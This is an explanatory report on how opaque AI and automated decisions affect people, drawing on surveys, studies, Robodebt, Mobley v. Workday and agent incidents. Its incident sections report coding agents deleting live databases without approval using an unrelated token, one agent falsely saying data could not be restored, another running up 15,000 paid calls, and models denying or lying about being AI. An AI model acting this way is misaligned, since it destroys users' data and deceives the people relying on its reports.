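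This is a good reason not to publish all reasoning text by default, but a much weaker reason to withhold the text behind one disputed refund, since nobody can train a model on a few paragraphs. A provider might reply that a rival could spread a million such requests over many accounts, and that it could not tell them from honest ones. It could still release single cases to a regulator or to an inspector bound by confidentiality, which would give a rival almost nothing.

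OpenAI also gave a safety reason for hiding reasoning text when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It argued that the text is useful for monitoring only if the model can write it freely. It therefore did not want to train the model to make the text follow its content rules or please users, and it did not want to show users the text without that training. Google's accidental training run supports the claim about monitoring, because a penalty on the reasoning text made the model mention its shortcuts less often. If customers could read all the reasoning, a company would be under pressure to make it inoffensive. A separate summariser relieves some of that pressure, because the company can clean up the summary and leave the reasoning alone.

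But only training on the text changes it, and a company could show the text to customers without training on it, even if they sometimes complained about what they read. Hiding the text for safety also means that only the provider can do the monitoring. A shop with ten thousand refusals a month may want to search its agent's reasoning for signs that something has gone wrong, and it can only do this badly with summaries. Anthropic's stated reason, "preventing misuse", is too brief to assess and could refer to copying, to harmful content in the text, or to both.

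The usual argument for keeping the 0.75 limit secret is that people would game the rule if they knew it. Burrell's account of deliberate secrecy includes this motive, since spammers and fraudsters adapt to whatever they learn about the system meant to stop them. The strength of this argument depends on what the company would disclose. If the shop announced that a new delivery address raises the score, a fraudster could easily use an old one. A record of disputed payments is harder to get rid of, so disclosing that factor would help fraudsters less.

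Keeping the limit secret may mostly affect honest people. Someone who can vary their score can halve the range of possible limits with each attempt, even if they see only whether they get a refund. Seven attempts would find a limit between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, because $2^7 = 128$. An organised fraudster with many accounts might manage this, although controlling the score that precisely would be hard. Since the customer with one coat has only one attempt, telling them about the score and the limit after the refusal would reveal little that a persistent fraudster could not learn anyway.

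Privacy is a reason to encrypt the reasoning, but it does not explain why the service's customer is not allowed to read it. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* presents encryption as a help to developers who cannot let OpenAI keep their conversations between requests. The shop stores the encrypted text so that OpenAI does not have to, which keeps another copy of the shop's customers' data off OpenAI's computers. This arrangement would protect those customers equally well if the shop had the key.

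A stronger privacy argument for withholding information from the affected person is that a trace can contain facts about somebody else. The dispute behind the score of 0.81 involved a previous tenant, who may not want the current one to know about it. But the shop could leave out the name and mention only a payment dispute at the address three years earlier. The customer would then know what to challenge, even if they could still guess whose dispute it was.

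Finally, companies want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI's 2024 announcement listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding reasoning text. For the fraud-scoring company, the scoring method is the whole product. But the customer could contest the decision with just the score, the limit and the main reason, and one such explanation would not let a competitor rebuild the system.

Someone who collects many explanations of a system's decisions might be able to rebuild the system, and simple systems are the easiest to rebuild. A credit formula based on missed payments, credit use and years with the bank has only four fixed numbers, so four suitably different applicants could work out all four by comparing their scores. Comparing scores would reveal far less about a neural network with millions of weights. A company with a simple formula therefore has a better case for secrecy, even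 though its customers could understand that formula more easily. Courts do not always accept a trade secret as a reason to refuse an explanation.

### Models whose reasoning anyone can read

Open-weight models have published weights, so others can run them on their own computers. A company that runs such a model can read and store its full reasoning text because it does not access the model through a provider. OpenAI itself has published open-weight models, called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process their raw reasoning and notes that its hosted models "will not offer this feature for the time being".

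OpenAI therefore does not always treat raw reasoning as too dangerous for outsiders to see. The difference between its two policies fits the commercial reason best, because a company that has given away a model's weights has much less to lose if somebody copies the model's reasoning. It fits the safety reason less well, since an open model's reasoning can also be rude or alarming.

A shop that wants a record of the model's reasoning still has to take care to keep one. The gpt-oss guide tells developers to drop earlier reasoning from the context once the model has given its final answer, so a shop that saves only the current context will lose it. The reasoning may also leave out what decided the case, as any model's reasoning can. With an open model, the shop rather than the provider decides whether to share the reasoning, and the customer gains nothing unless it does.

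### What 30 agent products disclose

The AI Agent Index covers much more than reasoning text. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents (1,350 fields in all) and recorded what they found as of 31 December 2025. The agents were 12 chat products, 5 that operate a web browser and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers used only public information, such as documentation, websites and demonstrations, and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Of the companies, 23% replied, and only four replies contained substantive comments.

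| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without a detailed trace | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No published results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
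| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |

The first figure probably makes the industry look more open than it is. Nearly all of the 30 agents depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, except for those from Chinese developers with their own models. The three providers now return only summaries of their models' reasoning, so some of the reasoning counted as visible was probably a summary too. Their policies also limit what almost every agent on the market can show. Those policies have become somewhat stricter since the index appeared, because the Claude models that leave out the summary by default were released after it.

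The gaps are largest on safety. The researchers found no public information for 17% of all fields, but for 56% of the safety fields (135 of 240). The share of empty safety fields was highest for business platforms, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat products at 44%. An empty field means only that the researchers found nothing public. They searched mainly in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed information in other languages, and a company may have run tests without publishing the results.

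The business platforms are also where agents most often start without a person. On six of them (Glean, Google's Gemini Enterprise, IBM's watsonx, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI's AgentKit), an event such as a new email or a database change can start an agent that finishes the task without human involvement. The researchers found no documented way to stop an agent on watsonx or n8n. HubSpot's Breeze requires a person's approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

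Connections between services were common by then. Twenty of the agents supported MCP, and six, all business platforms, supported A2A. But the agents were often hard for websites to identify. Seven had published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, only one signed its requests, and six identified themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

The index leaves out agents built for one specialised purpose, so it would not have included the refund agent or most services that screen job applicants or score loans. The researchers also chose popular products and large companies, so small suppliers might be more or less open. The index does show that the platforms on which a shop might build such an agent generally leave it to the business to tell customers they are dealing with an AI, so the shop decides whether the two-line email mentions a program.

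## Do users know that an AI decided, and do they notice what they are not told?

If a company doesn't tell them, people may not know that an AI was involved in a decision, what data it used, or how it weighed that data. They usually have to learn these things in that order, because someone has to know that a fraud score was used before they can ask how much it counted.

### The news feed that people took for complete

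Facebook's software selects the posts that appear in each person's news feed, the list of updates on the site's front page. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, asked 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, whether a public post by an imagined friend would appear in their news feeds. All but one used Facebook every day, yet 25 (62.5%) did not know that the software selected posts. When these 25 missed a friend's post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

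The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with all their friends' recent posts and one with only the posts Facebook had selected. Eleven of the people who had not known about the selection realized they had misjudged some of their friends. Seven had assumed that those friends never posted, and a few thought the friends had left Facebook. Some had concluded that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two were not close. They had wrongly blamed their friends for the missing posts, just as a customer might blame a clerk when an AI refused the refund.

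Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw what they had missed. But 21 came to appreciate the selection during the session, often because the hidden posts were trivial to them, such as birthday greetings between other people. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and 6 were less satisfied. Most had changed how they used the site, and one had stopped using it. The study had no control group, and the ten people who did not reply may have felt differently.

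The 15 participants who already knew about the selection knew little about the data behind it. One said, "there's something going on, I just don't know what it is exactly". Facebook was using close to 100,000 factors at the time, so users relied on theories, and some acted on them. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed the software favoured such posts. Other users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, although the pictures appeared so often because other people liked them.

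Participants had also not noticed, while using the feed, how the software ranked their friends. When the researchers let them choose which friends' posts should appear rarely, sometimes or mostly, they moved an average of 43% of their friends out of the group the software had put them in. One man found that the software had put his brother in the middle group.

### What surveys of awareness measure

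Larger surveys mostly ask whether people know that they use AI at all. In late 2024, Gallup asked nearly 4,000 US adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days. Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product that it counts as containing AI, such as weather apps, navigation apps and streaming services, and 99% had used at least one of them that week. The often-repeated figure that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it combines the 50% who said no with the 14% who were unsure.

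That figure is less reliable than it looks. Someone who checks a weather app but says they don't use AI may not know how forecasts work, or may not share Gallup's definition, which covers any computer system that does what normally requires human intelligence. The 36% who said yes may have been thinking only of ChatGPT, and may know no more about their weather app than anyone else. *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025) also describes Telescope, Gallup's partner in the study, as an AI investor.

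Three large surveys from 2026 asked different questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. The UK's Office for National Statistics surveyed 3,510 adults in Great Britain in June for its bulletin *Public opinions and social trends*. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026 for its *Public Engagement Survey* (2026).

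| Survey | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" | 36% at least several times a day, 34% less than several times a week |
| Pew Research Center | Whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results | 60% yes, 30% no, 10% not sure |
| Office for National Statistics | In which areas of life, if any, they had used AI in the past 12 months | 41% for work or education, 33% had not knowingly used it |
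| DSIT | Which types of AI they had used in the past three months | 56% text or speech generators, 54% digital assistants, 19% workplace systems that can act on their own |

The answers depend heavily on what people take "AI" to mean. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 1% named customer service assistants and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. A question about how often people interact with AI therefore probably measures mainly how often they knowingly use a chatbot. Naming specific products, as DSIT did, helps only if people can recognise those products.

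Giving people a definition of AI doesn't solve the problem either. The Office for National Statistics told its respondents that AI includes voice assistants and personalised recommendations for products, music and television. A third still said they had gone a year without knowingly using AI, including 66% of those aged 70 and over. Some of them surely avoid these services, but it is hard to believe that all of them went a year without seeing a recommended product. In 2023, the Office had asked people how often they thought they could recognise when they were using AI, and 55% of those aged 70 and over answered hardly ever or never. That question measures confidence, so a person who always feels sure but is often wrong would count as highly aware.

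Self-reports are least reliable for people whom an AI judges but who don't use it themselves. The hiring-software company Greenhouse surveyed 2,950 active job seekers in 2026. According to Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 70% said that nobody had clearly told them in advance that AI would evaluate them. HR Dive reported that one in five discovered it only after an interview had begun. An applicant whose CV a program rejected may never find out, and no survey of applicants can count the people who don't know. A better measure would compare what people believe with a record of what happened, as Eslami and colleagues did with 40 people, but this is much harder to do with 5,000.

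### Asking an AI whether it is one

People who suspect they are dealing with a program can ask it. *RealityTest* (2026), a standardised test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines how people ask and whether AI models answer truthfully. Such a test seems needed, because 62.6% of a representative sample of 503 UK adults had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, most often in customer service.

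Researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries short scenes from conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a program. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Another 18% were personal questions, such as "Are you married?", and 11% set a task that a program might fail, such as joining a video call. About 3% tried to trick the program, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions and provide a pancake recipe.

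The remaining 37% did not explicitly test the other party. Some of these participants had misunderstood the task and wrote that they would ask, instead of asking. Many others continued the conversation, ended it or looked for confirmation elsewhere. They had all been told to find out, so real customers, who have no such instructions, probably ask less often.

The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, without mentioning whether it should admit to being an AI. They then asked it the direct questions that participants had written. Another model sorted the answers into disclosures, evasions and claims to be human, and only clear disclosures counted towards the score. A model could therefore score low mostly by evading the questions rather than by claiming to be human.

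| Models and instructions | Answers that disclosed |
|---|---|
| 17 text models, in a role | 8% to 92% |
| 6 speech models, in a role | 10% to 57% |
| Six of the best models, with no role | 75% to 91% |
| The same six, in a role | 52% to 78% |
| The same six, told "Never say you are AI" | 3% to 27% |

Models from the same company could differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of cases and its GPT-5.1 in 86%. The wording of the question mattered more than the model. Wording accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. Language accounted for 1% to 3%. A customer who gets an evasive answer might therefore get a clear one by rephrasing the question.

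The last row matters most for unattended services, because the deployer writes the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI in almost 90% of cases when it had no role, and in under 5% after that one added sentence. Wynne tested eight flagship models in *Is This a Bot?*, and all of them obeyed in the same way. Seven also claimed to be human without any instruction to do so when the task rewarded it. Providers have released newer models since *RealityTest*, so its percentages are already dated, and a provider could train its models to refuse such an instruction. Until providers do, the shop can decide in advance what its AI tells a customer who asks.

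### Worse terms that people did not clearly notice

People can know that an AI is acting for them and what they told it, without being able to judge how well it does the job. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this on 69 of the company's staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for them, with a budget of $100 each and no human involvement once trading began.

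Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People exchanged actual goods based on only one of the all-Opus versions. They did not know which version was real, or how the versions differed, until they had answered a survey about all four.

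| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, people with the weaker model did get worse terms. The amounts sound small, but the median price was only $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. In the real market, 69 people made 186 deals, or about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each. At that rate, a person with Haiku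 would lose roughly

$$\frac{186}{69} \times (2.68 + 2.45) \approx 14$$

dollars, before counting the deals that Haiku never made. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be somewhat too high, because Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

The evidence on whether people noticed is weaker. They rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. That split is compatible with chance (p = 0.345), but with so few people, 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant, so some of them may have noticed something. The experiment does show that a disadvantage that was clear in the prices was at most faint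 in people's opinions.

The volunteers worked for an AI company and probably knew more than most people about differences between models, which makes their failure to notice more striking. But they were trading with colleagues and risked little, so they had less reason to look closely. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Some volunteers had told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic had allowed for those volunteers' higher asking prices. The model did make a difference, but the volunteers could not choose it. Anthropic could see the model's effect because it had 782 transactions to compare, while each volunteer had a handful of deals over very different objects.

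### Why people do not ask

People have little occasion to ask about a result that arrives finished. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, a self-contained piece of work such as a document or a program, with 8,621 in which it did not. Users who received an artifact were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask the model to explain its reasoning (3.1 points). The differences are modest, and some users may have tested the work elsewhere, where Anthropic could not see it. These users could at least ask questions during the conversation, whereas the customer with the coat first hears from the refund agent after the decision has been made.

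Fluent writing may also make people feel they have understood. Anthropic suggests, as one explanation for its figures, that users see no need to question Claude's output because it looks polished and functional. The comparison cannot separate the effect of polish from that of completeness, so this is the least well supported of the reasons. It is still plausible, because the models in the 2025 hint experiment wrote fluent reasoning that left out the hint that decided their answers.

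Users often have nothing to compare a result with. Of the 15 people in the Facebook study who knew about the selection, 12 had worked it out by comparing what they saw, for instance by noticing that a few friends appeared constantly and others hardly ever. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Years of membership made no noticeable difference. Seeing more results evidently does not reveal a hidden process unless the results look uneven, and a customer who has been refused once has no second case to compare.

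Checking also takes effort. Six participants in the same study had never adjusted their feed, and some of them said they could learn how if they were willing to spend the time. Asking can also offend. In *RealityTest*, people were less likely to ask directly in dating scenes, probably because the question would insult a real match. A customer who suspects that a program wrote a reply may hesitate for the same reason, since a clerk might have written it. And a 120-euro coat may not be worth an afternoon of emails with little hope of a proper answer.

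### When it is reasonable to rely on a system

Not asking can also be sensible. Jones compares people who don't know that their apps use AI to people who don't know every ingredient in a takeaway dinner. Most people could not explain how a lift or a painkiller works, and they could do very little if they used only what they understood. The Facebook study partly supports this view. The hidden selection helped many users, and more than half the participants came to think so.

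The comparison with dinner works because diners have other safeguards in place of understanding. Inspectors visit kitchens, people usually notice bad food, and a restaurant that poisons people loses customers. Someone with a nut allergy can ask what is in the sauce, and the cook can find out. A weather app does well by the same standard, even though nobody inspects it, because users learn the next day whether the forecast was right and can easily switch apps.

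Relying on the refund agent is hard to justify. The customer cannot tell whether 0.81 was a fair score, and the shop may never learn that it turned away an honest person, since its records look the same whether or not a refused customer was honest. The shop also keeps the 120 euros when it wrongly refuses a refund, so it has less reason to look for mistakes than a restaurant does. If the customer asks where the score came from, the shop cannot explain it. Reliance would be more reasonable if somebody independent regularly checked a sample of refusals, even if the customer never saw the results.

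Customer satisfaction is poor evidence that such checks are unnecessary. The volunteers in Project Deal were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service, even though the survey had shown many of them markets in which a weaker model got them worse terms.

The argument also assumes that people have chosen to rely on the system. Someone who orders a takeaway knows that a stranger cooked it, but a customer who thinks a clerk read their email is relying on the clerk, not the system. Many people would choose differently if they knew. In the Greenhouse survey, 38% of candidates had left a hiring process because it included an AI interview. The Office for National Statistics found that 27% of adults would trust AI with customer service but only 7% with decisions in business. Refusing a refund is customer service and also a business decision, but the email's wording gives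 the customer no reason to see it in those terms.

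## What goes wrong when no one can see how a decision was made?

The customer with the coat loses 120 euros. Hidden errors in real systems have cost people far more. Sometimes opacity causes the harm, because someone would have acted differently if they had known how the system worked. In other cases, the harm has a different cause and opacity only lets it continue. Telling the two apart requires asking who could have seen the error and how long it took for anyone to act on it.

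### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they had told the benefits agency. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. When the two records disagreed and the recipient did not resolve the difference with payslips or bank statements, the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights.

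Take someone who earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. A year has 26 fortnights, so averaging produces

$$\frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000$$

dollars of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The effect is easiest to see with an invented, simplified benefit that pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

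| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the person received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Correct benefit | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit according to averaging | None claimed | A$50 |

The system would calculate that the person had been overpaid A$450 on 13 occasions and demand A$5,850, even though they had reported everything correctly. Averaging also understates their income in the first half of the year, but this does not help them because they claimed no benefit then.

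People who receive benefits all year can also lose money if their earnings go up and down. Under the same invented rule, someone who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should get nothing and then A$500, an average of A$250 a fortnight. Averaging their earnings would give them only A$50 a fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. This is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

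Anyone who knew the rule could have found this error with a pocket calculator. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the pilot began, that averaging did not fit the law. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals started to overturn averaged debts in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to a level where decisions were published. The report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) has a section on the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme, including the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office.

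The recipients were in a worse position because they could know that a debt was wrong without knowing how the system had calculated it. Someone who confirmed a correct yearly total could even help create a debt they did not owe, because the system then averaged that total.

In a November 2019 court case, the government conceded that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero, according to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. The Commission's final report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese repeated in his *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

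Robodebt involved no AI model, so a tool for interpreting neural networks would not have helped. The opacity was institutional. The people who knew the rule was unlawful did not stop it, and the people who were suing, appealing or paying could not see the legal advice. The rule itself caused the harm, and opacity mainly prolonged it. Arguably, opacity also allowed the scheme to begin, since the government might never have started it if the 2014 advice had been public.

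### Mobley v. Workday

Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him, Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no recruiter read the application, but it doesn't show why he was rejected. A simple rule that every applicant must hold a certain licence would also reject people at that hour.

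Workday denies the claims, saying that employers control their own hiring and that its software does not screen people by race, age or disability. It also argued that US discrimination law did not cover it because it was neither the employer nor an employment agency. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In this legal sense, an agent is someone to whom an employer hands over part of its job, in this case rejecting applicants. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

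In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss further claims, which concern disability discrimination and California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd" for a company based in California, since the argument would apparently expose it to the laws of all 50 states instead. The refusal to dismiss means only that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if the allegations were true. As of July 2026, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

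Even so, the case shows why it matters that employers share a system. Suppose ten employers each use a different screening method, and each method wrongly rejects a certain qualified applicant with probability 0.2. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject this applicant is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same system with the same settings, it makes the same error every time, and the probability is 0.2. The average applicant suffers two wrong rejections out of ten either way. But with separate methods nearly everyone gets some interviews, while with a shared system one qualified applicant in five gets none. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Real employers set different requirements within the same software, so the true figure would lie somewhere in between.

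Mobley's more than 100 rejections are weak evidence of bias on their own. If an applicant had an independent 5% chance of getting through each time, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so the rejections probably had a common cause. That cause could be a biased system or a CV that did not suit the kind of job Mobley was applying for.

Discrimination only becomes visible when many applicants are compared. If a system passed 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones, most people in both groups would be rejected, and none of them could tell from their rejection that the rates differed. Each employer could compare its own applicants if it recorded their ages. Workday is better placed than anyone to compare results across employers, but it is also the defendant. A lawsuit can force companies to hand over such records, but three years after Mobley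 filed his, the two sides were still arguing largely about which laws apply. The discrimination may not have happened, but opacity has clearly delayed finding out whether it did.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had ordered it not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. It then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier state, could not restore the data, but it worked when he tried it. LatestLY quotes the posts in which he first repeated the agent's answer and then corrected it.

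The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin considered two possibilities, that the agent had made up its answer or that it lacked information about the rollback function. Both are plausible, because a model produces likely text about the software around it, just as it does on any other subject. A log of the agent's tool calls would have shown the deletion, but Lemkin needed the guide or a test to find out that the statement about rollback was false.

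Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, but nothing required the agent to wait for his approval before it deleted data. A barrier between the agent and the live database would have helped him more than better insight into the model. Replit began to add one afterwards by automatically separating development databases from those that customers use. Opacity did not cause the deletion, but it would have turned an outage into a permanent loss if Lemkin had believed the agent.

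Hidden facts played a larger part in a deletion on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the company's systems. The agent found that its login details did not match, and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and no person approved it.

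PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses. Crane did not know that it could also delete data, and writes that PocketOS would never have stored it otherwise. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, but that this one had the widest access possible and Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it obvious which kind to choose. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on whether customers could have limited a token properly, but they agree that PocketOS could not easily see what this one allowed. Opacity was a cause of the harm here, but it hid a permission setting in ordinary software rather than the workings of a model.

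It then made the damage last longer. Deleting the volume had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, and for more than 30 hours the company could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, while Crane helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had kept other copies elsewhere. By 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

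When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. The reply does not prove why the agent acted, although Crane calls it a confession and treats it as proof. The agent wrote it after the deletion and could have produced the same list by reading its instructions and the record of its actions. Claude's explanation that it had carried the 1 was just as fluent, but it did not match how Claude had done the calculation. The strong evidence is the deletion command itself, which both companies published.

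### Why some errors last for years

Crane knew within minutes that the database was gone and publicly alerted Railway within ten. Robodebt lasted more than four years. People notice a missing database because it stops them from working, but an incorrect debt notice or rejection looks just like a correct one. The complexity of the systems explains little of the difference, since Robodebt's rule was much simpler. Collections of AI incidents therefore probably overrepresent deleted databases relative to wrongful rejections.

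The number of people a silent error reaches is roughly

$$\text{wrong decisions} = \text{decisions per month} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{months until discovery}.$$

An online shop that refuses 10,000 refund requests a month, and is wrong in 2% of those refusals, will wrongly turn down 1,200 customers in six months. A clerk who refuses 200 requests a month with the same error rate would wrongly turn down 24. Complaints may not reveal the problem. If 3% of the wrongly refused customers complain, the shop receives six justified complaints a month, mixed in with the unjustified ones, and each looks like an isolated mistake.

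Some agents work so fast that they can do serious damage even when people discover the problem quickly. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by the security company Mandiant. A financial company was using an agent to correct irregularities in its accounts. When a corrupted entry made one of the agent's tools fail, the agent kept trying to fix the entry and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions before anyone stopped it. Nobody had attacked the system. A cap on spending would have limited the damage even if nobody had understood what the agent was doing.

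Once someone notices an error, they have to find out what happened. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from a report by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and so gains from such worries. Even if the true share is lower, a company that cannot retrace its agent's actions cannot tell a customer whether an error was a one-off, or find anyone else it harmed.

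### Why it is hard to object, and hard to know to whom

People can contest a decision only if they know what to dispute. A Robodebt recipient who had kept old payslips could prove what they had earned. The customer with the coat can prove the delivery date, but the shop never disputed the date, and the reason for the fraud score never reached the shop.

Winning an objection may not help anyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt debt in court in 2019, the government recalculated it to zero, which left the court with little to decide. The rule stayed in force for everybody else until another recipient's case later that year. A shop could do the same without any bad intent, by paying every customer who complains loudly enough and never examining the score. The people who lose most would then be those who do not complain, perhaps because they believe the system must have had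 a good reason.

When several companies are involved, each can also blame another. PocketOS stored the token, and Railway issued it and ran the deletion without asking for confirmation. Cursor built the agent, and Anthropic built the model. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the way the backups worked, and leaves Anthropic's share of the blame for later. Railway writes that the agent bypassed safeguards that already existed elsewhere in Railway's product. Of these companies, the rental firms and their customers had chosen only PocketOS.

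Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that failures like these are "everyone's and no one's" responsibility, because no single actor controls every link in the chain. They also object to the word "autonomous", which makes it sound as if the machine alone had decided and distracts from the people who set its permissions. Their second point fits PocketOS better than their first, because several identifiable choices would each have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. For example, Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and within days the company extended this delay to requests from software. Several people could have acted, but each could reasonably expect that someone else had.

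Keeping everything inside one organisation does not solve this either. A single government ran Robodebt, and its lawyers, managers and oversight bodies still failed to stop it. The Workday case is partly about whether anyone other than the employer made a decision. If employers believe the software only sorts applications, and Workday believes the employers decide, an applicant can receive a rejection that neither side thinks it made.

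### Are human decisions any easier to see?

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta gave an employee wrong technical advice on an internal forum. The employee followed it, which exposed sensitive data to other staff for two hours. Meta confirmed the leak to The Guardian (2026) and stressed that a human could also have given bad advice.

That defence has a serious philosophical argument behind it. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Nobody asks a judge or a recruiter for a record of their brain activity. They give reasons, which others assess. The paper concludes that explanations of automated decisions should take the same form, and that rules demanding more may set a higher standard than is useful.

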